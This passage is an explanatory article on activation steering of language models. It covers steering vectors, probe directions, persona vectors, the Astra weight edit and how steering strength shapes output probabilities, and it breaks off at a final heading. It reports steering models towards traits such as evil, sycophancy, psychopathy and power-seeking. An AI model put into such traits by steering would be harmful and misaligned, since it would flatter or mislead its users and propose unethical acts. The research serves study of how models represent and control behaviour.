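# Activation steering of language models, and why a character description in the prompt can override it

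## Hidden activations, prompts and personas

Activation steering changes what a language model writes while the model is running. A researcher adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes as it processes text. The model then continues from the altered values. The prompt and the model's weights, the parameters set during training, stay the same. Researchers have used activation steering to make models more truthful, more flattering, more likely to refuse requests, and more extraverted on a personality questionnaire.

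Developers can also get such changes in two more familiar ways. They can train the model further, which is dependable but needs data and computing power, or they can write instructions into the prompt, which takes almost no effort but which users can often get around. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, hoped that steering would be more robust than a prompt and need fewer resources than training. Steering requires access to the model's internals, so most of the experiments use models whose weights anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama family.

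### One token's path through a transformer

These models are transformers, which work on tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer first looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token. According to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), the vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

The vector then goes through a stack of layers, 80 of them in Llama 3.3 70B. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on the one token alone. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result, and *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update in one line:

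h (after the layer) = h (before the layer) + attention output + feed-forward output

The running total is the token's residual stream, and its value at a particular layer is the activation, h. The residual stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far, and it does no computing of its own.

This additive design makes steering simple. A researcher picks a layer and adds a term to its activation, so that h becomes h + αv, where v is the steering vector and α, the steering strength, sets how much of v is added. Later layers receive only the sum. What one layer adds persists unless a later layer removes it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do remove information by writing the negative of what they read from the stream. An added vector may therefore not reach the final layer intact.

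After its last layer, the model rescales the final activation and multiplies it by a large matrix to get one score for each token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. If the only tokens were "agree" with a score of 2 and "disagree" with a score of 1, softmax would give them probabilities of 73% and 27%. If steering raised the score of "disagree" by 2, the percentages would swap. The model draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs again for the next one.

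### How a system prompt stays in force

Information moves from one token to another only through attention. Each layer has several parallel attention heads, and each head computes three vectors from every token's activation: a query, a key and a value. The head takes the dot product of the current token's query with each available key, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and summing the results. Softmax turns these dot products into weights that add up to one. The head then takes the weighted average of the values, transforms it and adds the result to the current token's residual stream. A token contributes more when its key matches the query better, and most tokens contribute almost nothing.

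*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains that attention at each position draws only on that position and those before it. The keys and values of early tokens therefore do not change as the text grows, so the software can compute them once and store them in a key-value cache.

A system prompt is a block of text, placed before the user's first message, with instructions on how the model should respond. The developer of a product usually writes it. The model caches the prompt's keys and values at every layer, and every token of the reply attends over them. The five-hundredth word of an answer therefore has the same direct access to the instructions as the first, although its attention is spread over a longer text. Wu (2025) calculates in *On representation steering* that even a 400-token prompt adds well under 1% to the computation once the whole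 text reaches a few thousand tokens.

Models learn to follow system prompts through training. Attention gives a model access to the prompt, but nothing in the attention formula gives the prompt special rank. Meta trained the Llama 2 Chat models to adapt their responses to the system prompt, and OpenAI trains its models to follow an explicit order of precedence. In OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, the developer's message takes precedence over the user's when the two conflict. In one example, a developer assigns the model the role of a maths tutor for a ninth-grade pupil. Steering vectors are not messages, so such an order does not cover them.

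### Personas and the Assistant

A role like the maths tutor is a persona, the character a model answers as. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain where personas come from. In the first phase of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Predicting the words of a fictional character or a forum user requires some representation of that person, so the model learns to write in many voices. Further training then refines one of these characters, a helpful one called the Assistant. Users interact with the Assistant when no other character has been set. Marks and colleagues find this account useful but are unsure how completely it explains the behaviour of AI assistants.

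A persona prompt is text, often in the system prompt, that gives the model a different character. It can be as short as "You are an economist" or a longer description of someone's outlook, which is the kind that matters most in what follows. Frising and Balcells used a template that asks the model to respond "in a manner consistent with" a first-person description. They had Llama 3.3 70B write the descriptions by answering a personality questionnaire as various fictional characters. Answering as Tony Soprano, the mob boss in the television series *The Sopranos*, the model disagreed with the statement "I feel little concern for others" and explained: "I've got a certain loyalty to those around me". It added that he would not go out of his way for just anyone. The description never names him, so it can affect the model's behaviour only through the traits it conveys.

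Researchers can partly measure what such a prompt does inside the model. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles and asked three open models the same 240 questions under every prompt. They discarded answers that did not express the role and averaged the activations over the rest to get vectors for the characters. In all three models, these vectors varied most along a line from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to sober ones, such as reviewers and consultants. The default Assistant lay within 3% of the full range from the sober end.

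A persona prompt shifts activations in consistent directions, and a steering vector applies the same kind of shift directly. But on ordinary chat answers, the dimensions that separate characters accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the response. A short persona prompt also doesn't always displace the Assistant persona. When they told Qwen 3 32B that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it answered that it was a large language model developed by Alibaba's Tongyi Lab.

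### Concepts as directions

Steering assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that more of the concept corresponds to a larger component along that direction. This is called the linear representation hypothesis. Some early evidence came from word vectors, where subtracting "king" from "queen" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "man" from "woman", so a similar step leads from male to female in both pairs. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares concepts to thousands of sliders that the model sets anew for each input. The projection of an activation h onto a direction v is how far h lies along v. If v has length one, the projection is the dot product of h and v, and adding αv to h raises it by exactly α without changing anything at right angles to v. If the hypothesis holds, this turns one concept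 up and leaves the others alone.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong form, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak form, in which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong form. Several models, for example, represent the days of the week as points around a circle. The weak form has plenty of support but is hard to refute, and the evidence can depend on how the researcher defines the feature. In a small model trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished black pieces from white with only 62% to 75% accuracy, but distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. Some of the best-known proofs in favour of the hypothesis cover only a model's last layer, as Lee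 and colleagues point out, while steering is usually applied in the middle layers.

In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks depending on the strength at which it is added. This should be impossible if increasing the strength only ever added more of the same concept. He optimised the vector for this outcome, so it is weak evidence about how vectors made by simpler methods usually behave, though he sees no reason to regard those as more natural. Even when a direction works at one strength, it is safer to test it at others.

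### Where steering came from

The idea is older than today's chat models. By 2016, researchers could make a generated face smile by moving an image generator's internal values along a "smile" direction. For text, the Plug and Play Language Model (2020) used a separate classifier to shift activations towards a chosen attribute. In 2022, Subramani and colleagues extracted "steering vectors" from a frozen model, though each vector required its own optimisation run.

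Four papers from 2023 shaped the field as it is now. In June, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) reported in *Inference-Time Intervention* that simple classifiers applied to the activations of LLaMA 7B, an early Meta model, could identify true answers more reliably than the model produced them. The gap was about 40 percentage points on a set of questions built around common misconceptions. They then shifted the output of selected attention heads in the direction associated with truth. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, this raised the share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1%. Larger shifts made the answers less helpful, a tradeoff that recurs throughout this literature.

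In August 2023, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues introduced Activation Addition in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They made a vector from the activations for just one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Adding that vector made GPT-2-XL continue "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer raised the share of completions that mentioned the topic from about 2% to more than 90%.

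In October 2023, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan et al.) named the wider area and linked reading a concept such as honesty from a model's activations with controlling the model through the same representation. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli et al.) followed in December. It averaged over hundreds of prompt pairs to reduce noise and moved from raw text predictors to Llama 2 Chat, which already had an Assistant persona and had been trained to respond to system prompts. The models of 2023 are long obsolete, but adding a scaled vector to the residual stream is still the standard procedure.

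Because they worked with a chat model, Panickssery and colleagues could also test the vector against a system prompt that asked for the opposite behaviour. For most behaviours, the vector still moved the answers in its own direction. Two years later, however, Frising and Balcells found that steering Llama 3.3 70B had no visible effect on a personality test once the system prompt contained a character description. The prompt and the vector both act on the residual stream, the prompt through attention at every layer and the vector by direct addition. The question is what determines the model's answer when the prompt describes one character and the vector pushes towards another.

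## How a steering vector is made and added

The model's answers depend in part on what the steering vector contains, which depends on how researchers made it. In nearly every method, they collect texts that differ in some trait, record the model's activations on them, compute a direction from those activations, and add that direction to the model's activations as it writes. Researchers can do each step in different ways, so two steering experiments can differ in several steps at once.

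### From contrasting texts to a direction

Psychologists most often describe personality using the Big Five traits: extraversion, openness, conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) started from a public dataset with 5,000 texts labelled high and 5,000 labelled low for each trait. They ran the texts through models such as Llama 3 8B and kept the activation of each text's last token at every candidate layer.

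Attention only carries information forwards, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole text. But that activation also holds information for predicting the next word, which may have little to do with personality. Averaging over many tokens dilutes that information. Frising and Balcells found that the response to increasing strength was steady for vectors made from activations averaged over the prompt, but not for last-token vectors.

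The simplest way to turn the recordings into a direction is the difference in means:

v = (average h over texts with the trait) − (average h over texts without it)

The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common, such as the language they are written in, and keeps whatever differs between them. If the extraverted texts are also chattier or longer, the vector will contain some chattiness or length, so researchers try to match the two sets in everything except the trait.

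How far a steering strength α moves an activation also depends on the vector's length. If v is the raw difference, α = 1 moves an activation by the gap between the two averages. Bhandari and colleagues instead divide v by its length, so that α is a distance in activation space. An α of 8 in one paper may therefore move an activation as far as an α of 1 in another.

A regression direction uses a score for each text in place of two groups. The researcher looks for the vector w and the constant b that make this sum, taken over all texts, as small as possible:

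sum of (score − b − w · h)²

The fitted w serves as the steering vector. Frising and Balcells fitted theirs to the trait scores of 406 fictional characters. With enough data, w = C⁻¹c, where c lists how strongly each entry of the activation varies with the score, and the matrix C records how the entries vary with one another. When there are only two scores and equally many texts for each, c is the difference in means times a constant, so w points in the direction of the difference in means multiplied by C⁻¹. Multiplying by C⁻¹ corrects for entries that rise and fall together. This makes w better at predicting the trait score from activations, but can make it worse at producing the trait when added to them.

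### A worked example

Suppose a model's activations had only three entries. In the invented numbers below, the first entry rises with both extraversion and informal wording, the second rises only with informal wording, and the third depends on neither.

| Text | Activation | Extraversion score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extraverted, informal | (5, 3, 1) | 5 |
| Extraverted, formal | (2, 0, 0) | 5 |
| Introverted, informal | (3, 3, 0) | 1 |
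| Introverted, formal | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |

The extraverted texts average (3.5, 1.5, 0.5) and the introverted ones average (1.5, 1.5, 0.5), so the difference in means is v = (2, 0, 0). The regression gives w = (2, −2, 0) and b = 1, which fit all four scores exactly. The first text's score, for example, is 1 + 2×5 − 2×3 = 5.

For reading, w is clearly better than v. The projections of the four texts onto v are 5, 2, 3 and 0, which puts the informal introvert above the formal extravert. The regression avoids this mistake by using the second entry to subtract informality from the first.

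Steering with v takes the formal introvert to (2, 0, 1), almost the same as the formal extravert's (2, 0, 0). It takes the informal introvert to (5, 3, 0), again close to its extraverted counterpart. A fair comparison requires shrinking w from its length of 2.83 to the length of v, which gives (1.41, −1.41, 0). Adding that to the formal introvert gives (1.41, −1.41, 1). The first entry rises less than it did with v, and the second falls below its value in any of the four texts. Half of the change makes the text more formal, and the later layers must process a combination that ordinary text may never produce.

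The result would be reversed if the later layers computed extraversion by subtracting the second entry from the first. The shortened w would then raise that quantity by 2.83, and v would raise it by only 2. The outcome depends on what the later layers compute, which the regression doesn't measure. A regression or classifier that predicts a trait from activations is called a probe. An accurate probe proves only that the information is present at that layer, and the model may not use it.

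### Probe directions against differences in means

*The Steerable Self* compares difference-in-means vectors with probe directions in small Llama models trained to follow instructions. It steered all five traits towards both the high and the low end, and a judge scored how strongly the outputs expressed each trait. Adding difference-in-means vectors gave the most consistent response towards both ends, and raised the average score by about 25% at the best layer. Steering with probe directions did not shift behaviour reliably, although its effect peaked at the same layers. Directional ablation, which removes an activation's component along a direction instead of adding to it, was also unreliable.

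In *Not Neurotic Enough!*, which appears to present the same experiments, Sheta reports the results by trait. Agreeableness and extraversion responded most reliably to steering, while neuroticism was hard to raise or lower. Sheta still counts activation addition as working on all five traits, so neuroticism presumably moved a little. Sheta also says that probe steering and ablation gave partial control at best, a slightly more favorable assessment than the one in *The Steerable Self*.

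These models are small, and a judge's score is a different measure from answers to a questionnaire. Still, the result fits what others have seen. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) describes Frising and Balcells' regression directions as effective probes but weaker steering vectors. Their steering may have had no visible effect under a character description partly because the vectors were weak to begin with. That can't be the whole reason, because the same vectors did change the model's answers to forced-choice questions when the prompt contained no description.

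Probe directions sometimes work. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) steers the Big Five personality traits with vectors derived from probes and checks the result with a standard 44-item questionnaire. In ordinary probe steering of several traits, adding one trait's vector shifts the activations away from those the next trait's probe was trained on, and the model can become incoherent. The paper's method instead trains each new probe on activations that the earlier vectors have already shifted.

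A researcher can also skip the recordings and optimise the vector directly, as Subramani and colleagues did in 2022. The researcher starts from an arbitrary v, measures the probability the steered model assigns to the desired answers, and adjusts v by gradient descent to raise it. The fit therefore accounts for the later layers, which removes the main weakness of a probe. According to Hewitt, such vectors steer better than differences in means while keeping the text's quality. The drawbacks are the computing time and the need for examples of the desired output.

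### Persona vectors

Most of the work in computing a difference in means is collecting good contrasts. In 2025, Chen and colleagues automated this step with a pipeline that needs only a trait's name and a short description. They called the resulting directions persona vectors and focused on three traits: evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and the tendency to make up facts.

A language model uses the description to write pairs of opposing system prompts, one asking for the trait and one asking for its absence, along with questions that could bring out the trait. The model under study answers every question under both kinds of prompt. A second language model scores how strongly each answer expresses the trait, and the pipeline drops answers that don't match their prompt, such as a kind reply to a prompt asking for evil. The pipeline then averages the activations over the tokens of each remaining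 answer, and subtracts the average for answers without the trait from the average for answers with it. This yields one candidate vector per layer, and Chen and colleagues picked the layer where steering worked best. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents persona vectors as a counterpart to shaping character through training data, and notes that a negative α suppresses a trait.

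The prompts that ask for the trait are used only to make the vector. When Chen and colleagues add the vector to a model that has not been told to show the trait, the model starts to flatter or to propose unethical acts. They say the reason for this transfer is unclear, but they guess that a persona persists over many tokens, so activations recorded while a model expresses a trait also predict what it will write next.

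They also used the vectors to predict how strongly an answer would express a trait. They gave the model system prompts that ranged from discouraging the trait to encouraging it, and projected the activation at the last prompt token, before the model had written anything, onto the persona vector. The projection correlated with the trait's expression in the answer at 0.75 to 0.83. Much of this correlation came from the difference between prompts that encouraged the trait and prompts that discouraged it. Among prompts of the same kind, the projection predicted the trait's expression less well.

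A system prompt can move an activation along the same line as a steering vector. If a persona prompt lowers the activation's projection onto that line by 3, a researcher can restore the projection by adding 3 back. The model's earlier behaviour may still not return, because the prompt also changes the activation in many other directions and every later layer can still attend to the prompt.

### Choosing where to add it

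To steer a model, a researcher attaches a small function to the chosen layer. Each time the layer finishes, the function replaces h with h + αv and passes the result on. Before doing this at full strength, Bhandari and colleagues test which way the vector pushes. They apply it weakly in both directions and keep the sign that changes the next-token probabilities more. Because a large change could mean either more or less of the trait, they then compare the outputs with descriptions of the trait and flip the sign if it is wrong. This test is useful because, for some concepts, the "more" vector produces less of the trait.

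Researchers usually choose the layer by trial and error. Bhandari and colleagues add a tiny amount of the vector at each layer on neutral prompts. They measure how much the next-token probabilities shift and how often the most likely token changes, then choose the most responsive layer for each trait. They also select a second layer for each prompt and split the steering strength between the two layers at 0.8 and 0.2. Their measurements capture general sensitivity to the vector, so a layer where any disturbance strongly affects the output would also rank high.

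Adding a steering vector at several layers instead of one also makes the total addition larger. The residual stream is a running total, so adding αv at each of ten layers leaves 10αv in the stream by the tenth, unless something in between removes part of it. A per-layer strength is therefore hard to interpret without the number of layers.

Steering can also happen at different points within a layer. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compare three points: before the feed-forward part, directly after it, and at the end of the layer, once the feed-forward output has joined the residual stream. In a Llama model, they found that the feed-forward output made up only 40% to 70% of the size of the layer's total output, so steering that output alone misses much of what the layer produces. Averaged over tasks and models, steering at the end of the layer came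 within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of retraining the whole model, while training 0.04% as many parameters.

Their interventions were small trained functions of h, whereas αv is a constant vector. Adding αv to the feed-forward output just before it enters the residual stream therefore gives the same sum as adding αv to the stream just afterwards. The choice between these two places matters only when the added vector depends on the values it is added to.

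Even a constant vector's effect depends greatly on which tokens it is added to. Turner and colleagues added theirs to the first tokens of the prompt, while Panickssery and colleagues added theirs to every token after the user's question.

- **The last prompt token only.** The model computes the first word of its answer from this token's activation, so the vector affects that word directly. Later words feel it only through the altered first words and through attention to the steered token.
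- **All prompt tokens.** The vector changes the keys and values that the model caches for the whole prompt in the layers above the injection site, including those of a persona description. Everything the model writes afterwards draws on the altered cache.
- **Every generated token.** Each new word gets its own push, so the effect does not fade as the answer gets longer. The cached prompt stays as it was.

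On a personality test, the choice of which tokens to add the vector to can determine whether steering works at all. If the model answers each item with a single digit, it computes that digit at the last prompt token, before it has generated anything. A vector added only to generated tokens would therefore leave every answer unchanged at any strength, with or without a persona prompt. Experiments on such tests need to add the vector to at least the last prompt token.

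### From the added vector to the next word

Once added, αv affects the output in two ways. The residual stream carries it to the last layer, where it changes the scores directly, and it also changes what the layers in between compute.

The matrix that produces the scores has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Leaving aside the final rescaling, the vector's direct effect is to change each token's score by the dot product of αv with that token's row. For example, the three-entry model might be responding to the statement "I enjoy large parties". If the rows for "agree" and "disagree" differ only in their first entry, which is 0.7 for "agree" and 0.2 for "disagree", then the two scores are equal for the formal introvert, whose activation is (0, 0, 1), and each answer has a probability of 50%. Adding v = (2, 0, 0) raises the score for "agree" above the score for "disagree" by 2 × (0.7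 − 0.2) = 1.

That gap is also the log-odds, the logarithm of one answer's probability divided by the other's:

log (P(agree) / P(disagree)) = score(agree) − score(disagree)

A log-odds of 1 gives "agree" a probability of 73%. The regression direction, shortened to the same length, would add only 0.71 to the log-odds and bring the probability to 67%.

The indirect effect is harder to predict. Each later attention head computes its queries, keys and values from the steered activation, so a steered token may draw on different parts of the prompt than it otherwise would. The feed-forward parts respond as well. In Llama, Qwen and most other recent models, they have the following form, where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and φ is a fixed curve that is nearly flat for strongly negative inputs:

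output = W₃ (φ(W₁h) ⊙ W₂h)

The factor φ(W₁h) works as a set of gates that determine how much of each entry of W₂h gets through. Adila and colleagues work out what happens to the output when h changes by a small amount Δ:

change in output ≈ W₃ [ (φ′(W₁h) ⊙ W₂h) ⊙ W₁Δ + φ(W₁h) ⊙ W₂Δ ]

Here φ′ is the slope of the curve. In the first term the added vector opens or closes gates, and in the second it passes through gates that are already open. Both terms are proportional to Δ, so doubling a small Δ doubles its effect. Both also depend on the prompt through h, so the same αv can have a large effect after one prompt and a small one after another. Where the gates are shut and the curve is flat, the vector changes almost nothing. The approximation holds only for small Δ, and its error grows roughly with the square of Δ's length.

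Each attention and feed-forward part rescales its input to a standard size before using it. When αv is very long, it makes up most of the rescaled input, and the prompt's contribution shrinks in proportion. This is one reason strong steering can damage the text.

### Constant vectors, biases and the Astra edit

The feed-forward part finishes by multiplying its internal values, here called m, by a matrix W₃. Some models also add a bias, a list of numbers b that is the same for every input. With steering at the end of the layer, the residual stream becomes

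h + W₃m + b + αv = h + W₃m + (b + αv)

Adding a constant vector at every token is the same as changing the layer's bias from b to b + αv. If the model has no bias there, αv becomes the bias. The equivalence fails if the vector is added only at some tokens, because a bias applies to all of them. The altered model can be saved and run without any extra code, so a constant steering vector amounts to a very small, fixed change to the weights. A persona prompt can't change the vector, but it can change the activation the vector is added to and what the later layers do with the sum.

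A change to W₃ is more flexible. Suppose an editor adds to W₃ the matrix v sᵀ, in which every column is a multiple of the same vector v and the vector s lists the multiples. The layer then adds

(W₃ + v sᵀ) m = W₃m + (s · m) v

The direction of the push is still fixed, but the number s · m replaces α. This number depends on the layer's current internal values, so the push varies from token to token and can change sign.

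GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, made an edit of this kind in the autumn of 2026. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, asked it to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, better at mathematics without training it. On 93% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the small model repeated the same few lines of reasoning until it reached its length limit. Astra changed 0.016% of the small model's weights, and its score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

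*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) gives formulas for the edit. Astra wrote four short passages of reasoning that made progress and paired each with a version that looped. It recorded the activations at one layer and took the normalised difference in means as the loop direction v. Each column of W₃ points partly along v, so it pushes the model towards looping when the corresponding entry of m is active. Astra subtracted a multiple of the component along v from selected columns. Subtracting the component once removes the push towards looping, while subtracting it six times produces a push five times as strong in the opposite direction.

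On practice problems, subtracting the part once from every column in two layers raised accuracy from about 9% to 33%, and subtracting it three times raised accuracy to 48%. Doing the same with a random direction reached only 12.5%, which is good evidence that the direction mattered. Astra settled on a factor of six, applied only to the 64 columns in each layer that contributed most to the loop direction on looping text. Those columns are most active when the model loops, so the correction is largest then.

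Takehi and colleagues present this as a language model editing weights "natively". Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* that it is activation steering whose strength depends linearly on the current activations. The formula above shows that they are right about what the edited model computes. They call s the sensing vector, and they improved the edit further by training s while keeping the direction fixed.

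Wang and colleagues also found that Astra's short synthetic texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's own looping answers. Barry chose s by a different method and found a smaller advantage. The model scored 51.7% on MATH-500 with Astra's direction and 47.8% with one taken from its own text. Clean contrasts may matter more than realistic ones, but both results concern looping, which is much easier to isolate in a short text than a personality is.

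The gain is less impressive than it looks. Qwen3.5-0.8B ships with its long reasoning mode switched off, and Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports an independent re-run in which the unedited model scored 44% to 52% in that setting. Astra's edits stopped the looping that was hiding an ability the model already had. They achieved very little on Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops, where the score rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

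## How steering strength changes behaviour

Astra had to decide how many times to subtract the loop direction, and every steering experiment requires a similar choice of strength, α. If α is too small, nothing visible changes, and if it is too large, the model writes nonsense. The effect of values in between is easiest to work out for a model that must choose between two answers.

### The S-shaped response

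Let z be the log-odds of "agree" against "disagree" before steering. When α is small, the vector's direct and indirect effects on the log-odds are both roughly proportional to α. To first order, which means ignoring α² and higher powers, the steered log-odds are

log (P(agree) / P(disagree)) = z + kα

The slope k is the change in log-odds per unit of strength. It depends on the vector, the injection site and the text the model is reading. The two probabilities add up to one, so solving for P(agree) gives

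P(agree) = σ(z + kα) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z + kα)))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. With the invented values z = −2 and k = 1, it gives:

| Strength α | Log-odds of "agree" | Probability of "agree" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.88 |

Each unit of α adds the same amount, k, to the log-odds, but the probability p rises at a rate of kp(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and close to zero near 0% and 100%. If z were −6, the same increase in α from 0 to 4 would raise the probability of "agree" only from 0.2% to 12%.

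*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports an S-shaped response to steering strength, with roughly linear effects between −1 and 1 in the paper's own units and weaker effects beyond that range. The paper's mathematical model also accounts for the context in the prompt. It assumes that steering shifts log-odds linearly, and it fits the data well.

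### Why recorded answers move in steps

Many tests record only the model's answer. If the model always gives its most likely answer, in this example it will answer "disagree" at every strength below 2 and "agree" at every strength above 2. These tests would miss the rise in the probability of "agree" from 12% at strength 0 to almost 50% just below strength 2.

Each questionnaire item has its own z and k, and its answer flips when α passes −z/k. Suppose five items have k = 1 and starting log-odds z of −1, −2, −3, −6 and −8. Raising α from 0 to 4 flips the first three answers but not the other two, although it shifts all five log-odds by 4. If every item had started at −6, the total score would not have changed. An unchanged score could therefore mean that the vector has no effect, or that it has not yet pushed any answer past its threshold.

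Reading the answer probabilities directly avoids this problem. Sampling many answers also recovers the curve, but only where the answer is common enough to appear. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) point out in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that steering can make a concept's words more likely but still too rare to appear in the samples. With z = −6, raising α from 0 to 2 makes "agree" about seven times as likely, but it would still appear less than once on average in 32 sampled answers.

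### Choosing among many words

A model that writes free text chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived how the probabilities of these tokens depend on the steering strength α. They used a simplified model with no attention or feed-forward layers, in which a matrix W turns the activation h directly into scores. Steering changes the scores from Wh to W(h + αv), where v is a difference in means. They also assumed that every token belongs to exactly one concept, every text contains tokens from only one concept, and the model has learned the frequencies in its training data perfectly. They acknowledge that real text is not like this, but the assumptions isolate the effect of strength.

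The result depends on one number per token, M. It is the token's average log-probability after texts with the target concept, minus its average log-probability after the contrasting texts. A token's score equals its log-probability plus a constant that is the same for all tokens, so adding αv raises the score by αM, again up to a shared constant. Softmax cancels the constants, which leaves

P(token at strength α) = P(token) × e^(αM) / (sum of P × e^(αM) over all tokens)

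With only two tokens, this is exactly the S-shaped curve, and k is the difference between their values of M. With three or more, the behaviour is different. Suppose a model completes "The evening was" with one of three words. The numbers are again invented, and the percentages are rounded.

| Word | M | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 6 | α = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ordinary | 0 | 90% | 53% | 10% | 0.4% | 0.01% |
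| pleasant | 1 | 9.9% | 43% | 58% | 20% | 3% |
| ecstatic | 2 | 0.1% | 3% | 32% | 80% | 97% |

The vector favours "pleasant" over "ordinary" at every strength, but the probability of "pleasant" peaks near α = 3.4 and then falls. A token's probability rises with α as long as its M is above the average M, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. Stronger steering raises that average, which eventually exceeds the M of most tokens. Probability rises throughout only for the tokens with the highest M and falls throughout only for those with the lowest. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than tokens inside it.

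The pattern is simpler when the probabilities of all the tokens in a concept are added together. The target concept's total probability always rises with α, along an S-shaped curve. If none of a concept's tokens has the highest or lowest value of M, its total probability falls to zero at very large positive or negative α.

Their third result concerns cross-entropy, the average of −log P over the tokens that actually come next in a text, which is higher when the model predicts worse. Near α = 0 it increases by

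½ × (average variance of M) × α²

Doubling a small steering strength α doubles the shift in log-odds but quadruples the damage to prediction, because the damage grows with α² rather than α. Mild steering therefore does little damage relative to its effect. It still does some damage in this analysis, which assumes a perfectly trained model with no errors for steering to correct.

They then tested these patterns on eleven real models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B, and on twelve concepts such as joy, evil and mathematics. For their main experiments, they took the average activation over 500 texts that expressed the concept and subtracted the average over 500 texts generated from an empty prompt. They added multiples of this difference to the activations of all prompt tokens at a middle layer. Most of the tokens that were likeliest at α = 200 showed the predicted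 rise and fall, and a few rose throughout. For joy, these tokens included "happiness" and "ecstatic", and for mathematics, "algebra" and "Pythagorean". Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around α = 0 in every model.

The S-shaped curve was less dependable for whole concepts. Another language model judged whether sampled texts expressed the concept, and the curve appeared more often than not. It was cleaner for joy than for lying, and steering at early layers often disrupted it. Over some ranges of α, a punctuation mark became the most likely token and displaced the concept. In one model steered towards evil, the concept seemed to rise early and then dip because the judge had counted words like "cold" and "sad" as evil. A more precise prompt for the judge greatly reduced this false peak.

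### Preference and utility

A model can come to prefer one answer over another while losing the ability to write either of them. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, therefore measure the two effects separately. They take a question with two matched answers, one that expresses the target concept and one that expresses its opposite. If the model writes them with probabilities P₊ and P₋, then

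preference = log (P₊ / P₋)

utility = log ((P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋))

Preference is the log-odds of the first answer against the second. Utility is the log-odds of writing either answer against anything else, and is a proxy for the model's ability to give a coherent and relevant reply. Suppose steering changes the probability of the first answer, P₊, from 0.03 to 0.003 and that of the second, P₋, from 0.01 to 0.0001. Preference rises from 1.1 to 3.4, but utility falls from −3.2 to −5.8 because the model now rarely writes either answer. A forced-choice test that compares only the listed answers measures preference and doesn't detect the drop in utility.

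Xu and colleagues tracked preference and utility in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using a psychopathy test, questions about power-seeking and ten other concepts. Preference changed almost linearly at small strengths, then nonlinearly, and finally levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength, declined as the strength grew in either direction, and eventually levelled off too. Small trained changes to the weights produced curves similar in shape to those from steering vectors.

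To explain this, they suppose that ordinary text keeps activations close to a limited region of activation space, the only region in which the later layers learned to work. Strong steering moves activations out of it. They represent the loss with a factor D(α), which is close to 1 inside the region and falls towards 0 outside it:

preference = (kα + c) × D(α) + b

utility = u × D(α) + b′

The letters c, b, u and b′ are constants. While D is close to 1, preference follows a straight line. At larger positive or negative strengths, D falls, which shrinks the effect of kα and lowers utility. These formulas matched the measurements closely, with an R² above 0.95 in most settings (1 would be a perfect fit). The close match is limited evidence for the explanation, because the preference formula has nine adjustable numbers, including separate settings of D for positive and negative strengths, and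 a formula that flexible can match many smooth curves.

The psychopathy test also shows that a steering effect can be small even when the preference curve is smooth. Difference-in-means vectors produced smooth curves, with R² values of 0.97 and 0.98, but raised accuracy from 50% without steering to only 53% in Gemma and 55% in Qwen. Xu and colleagues' directly optimised vectors raised it to between 88% and 99%. At the strengths used, the difference-in-means vectors were evidently too weak to move most answers past the threshold.

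### Why strong steering breaks the text

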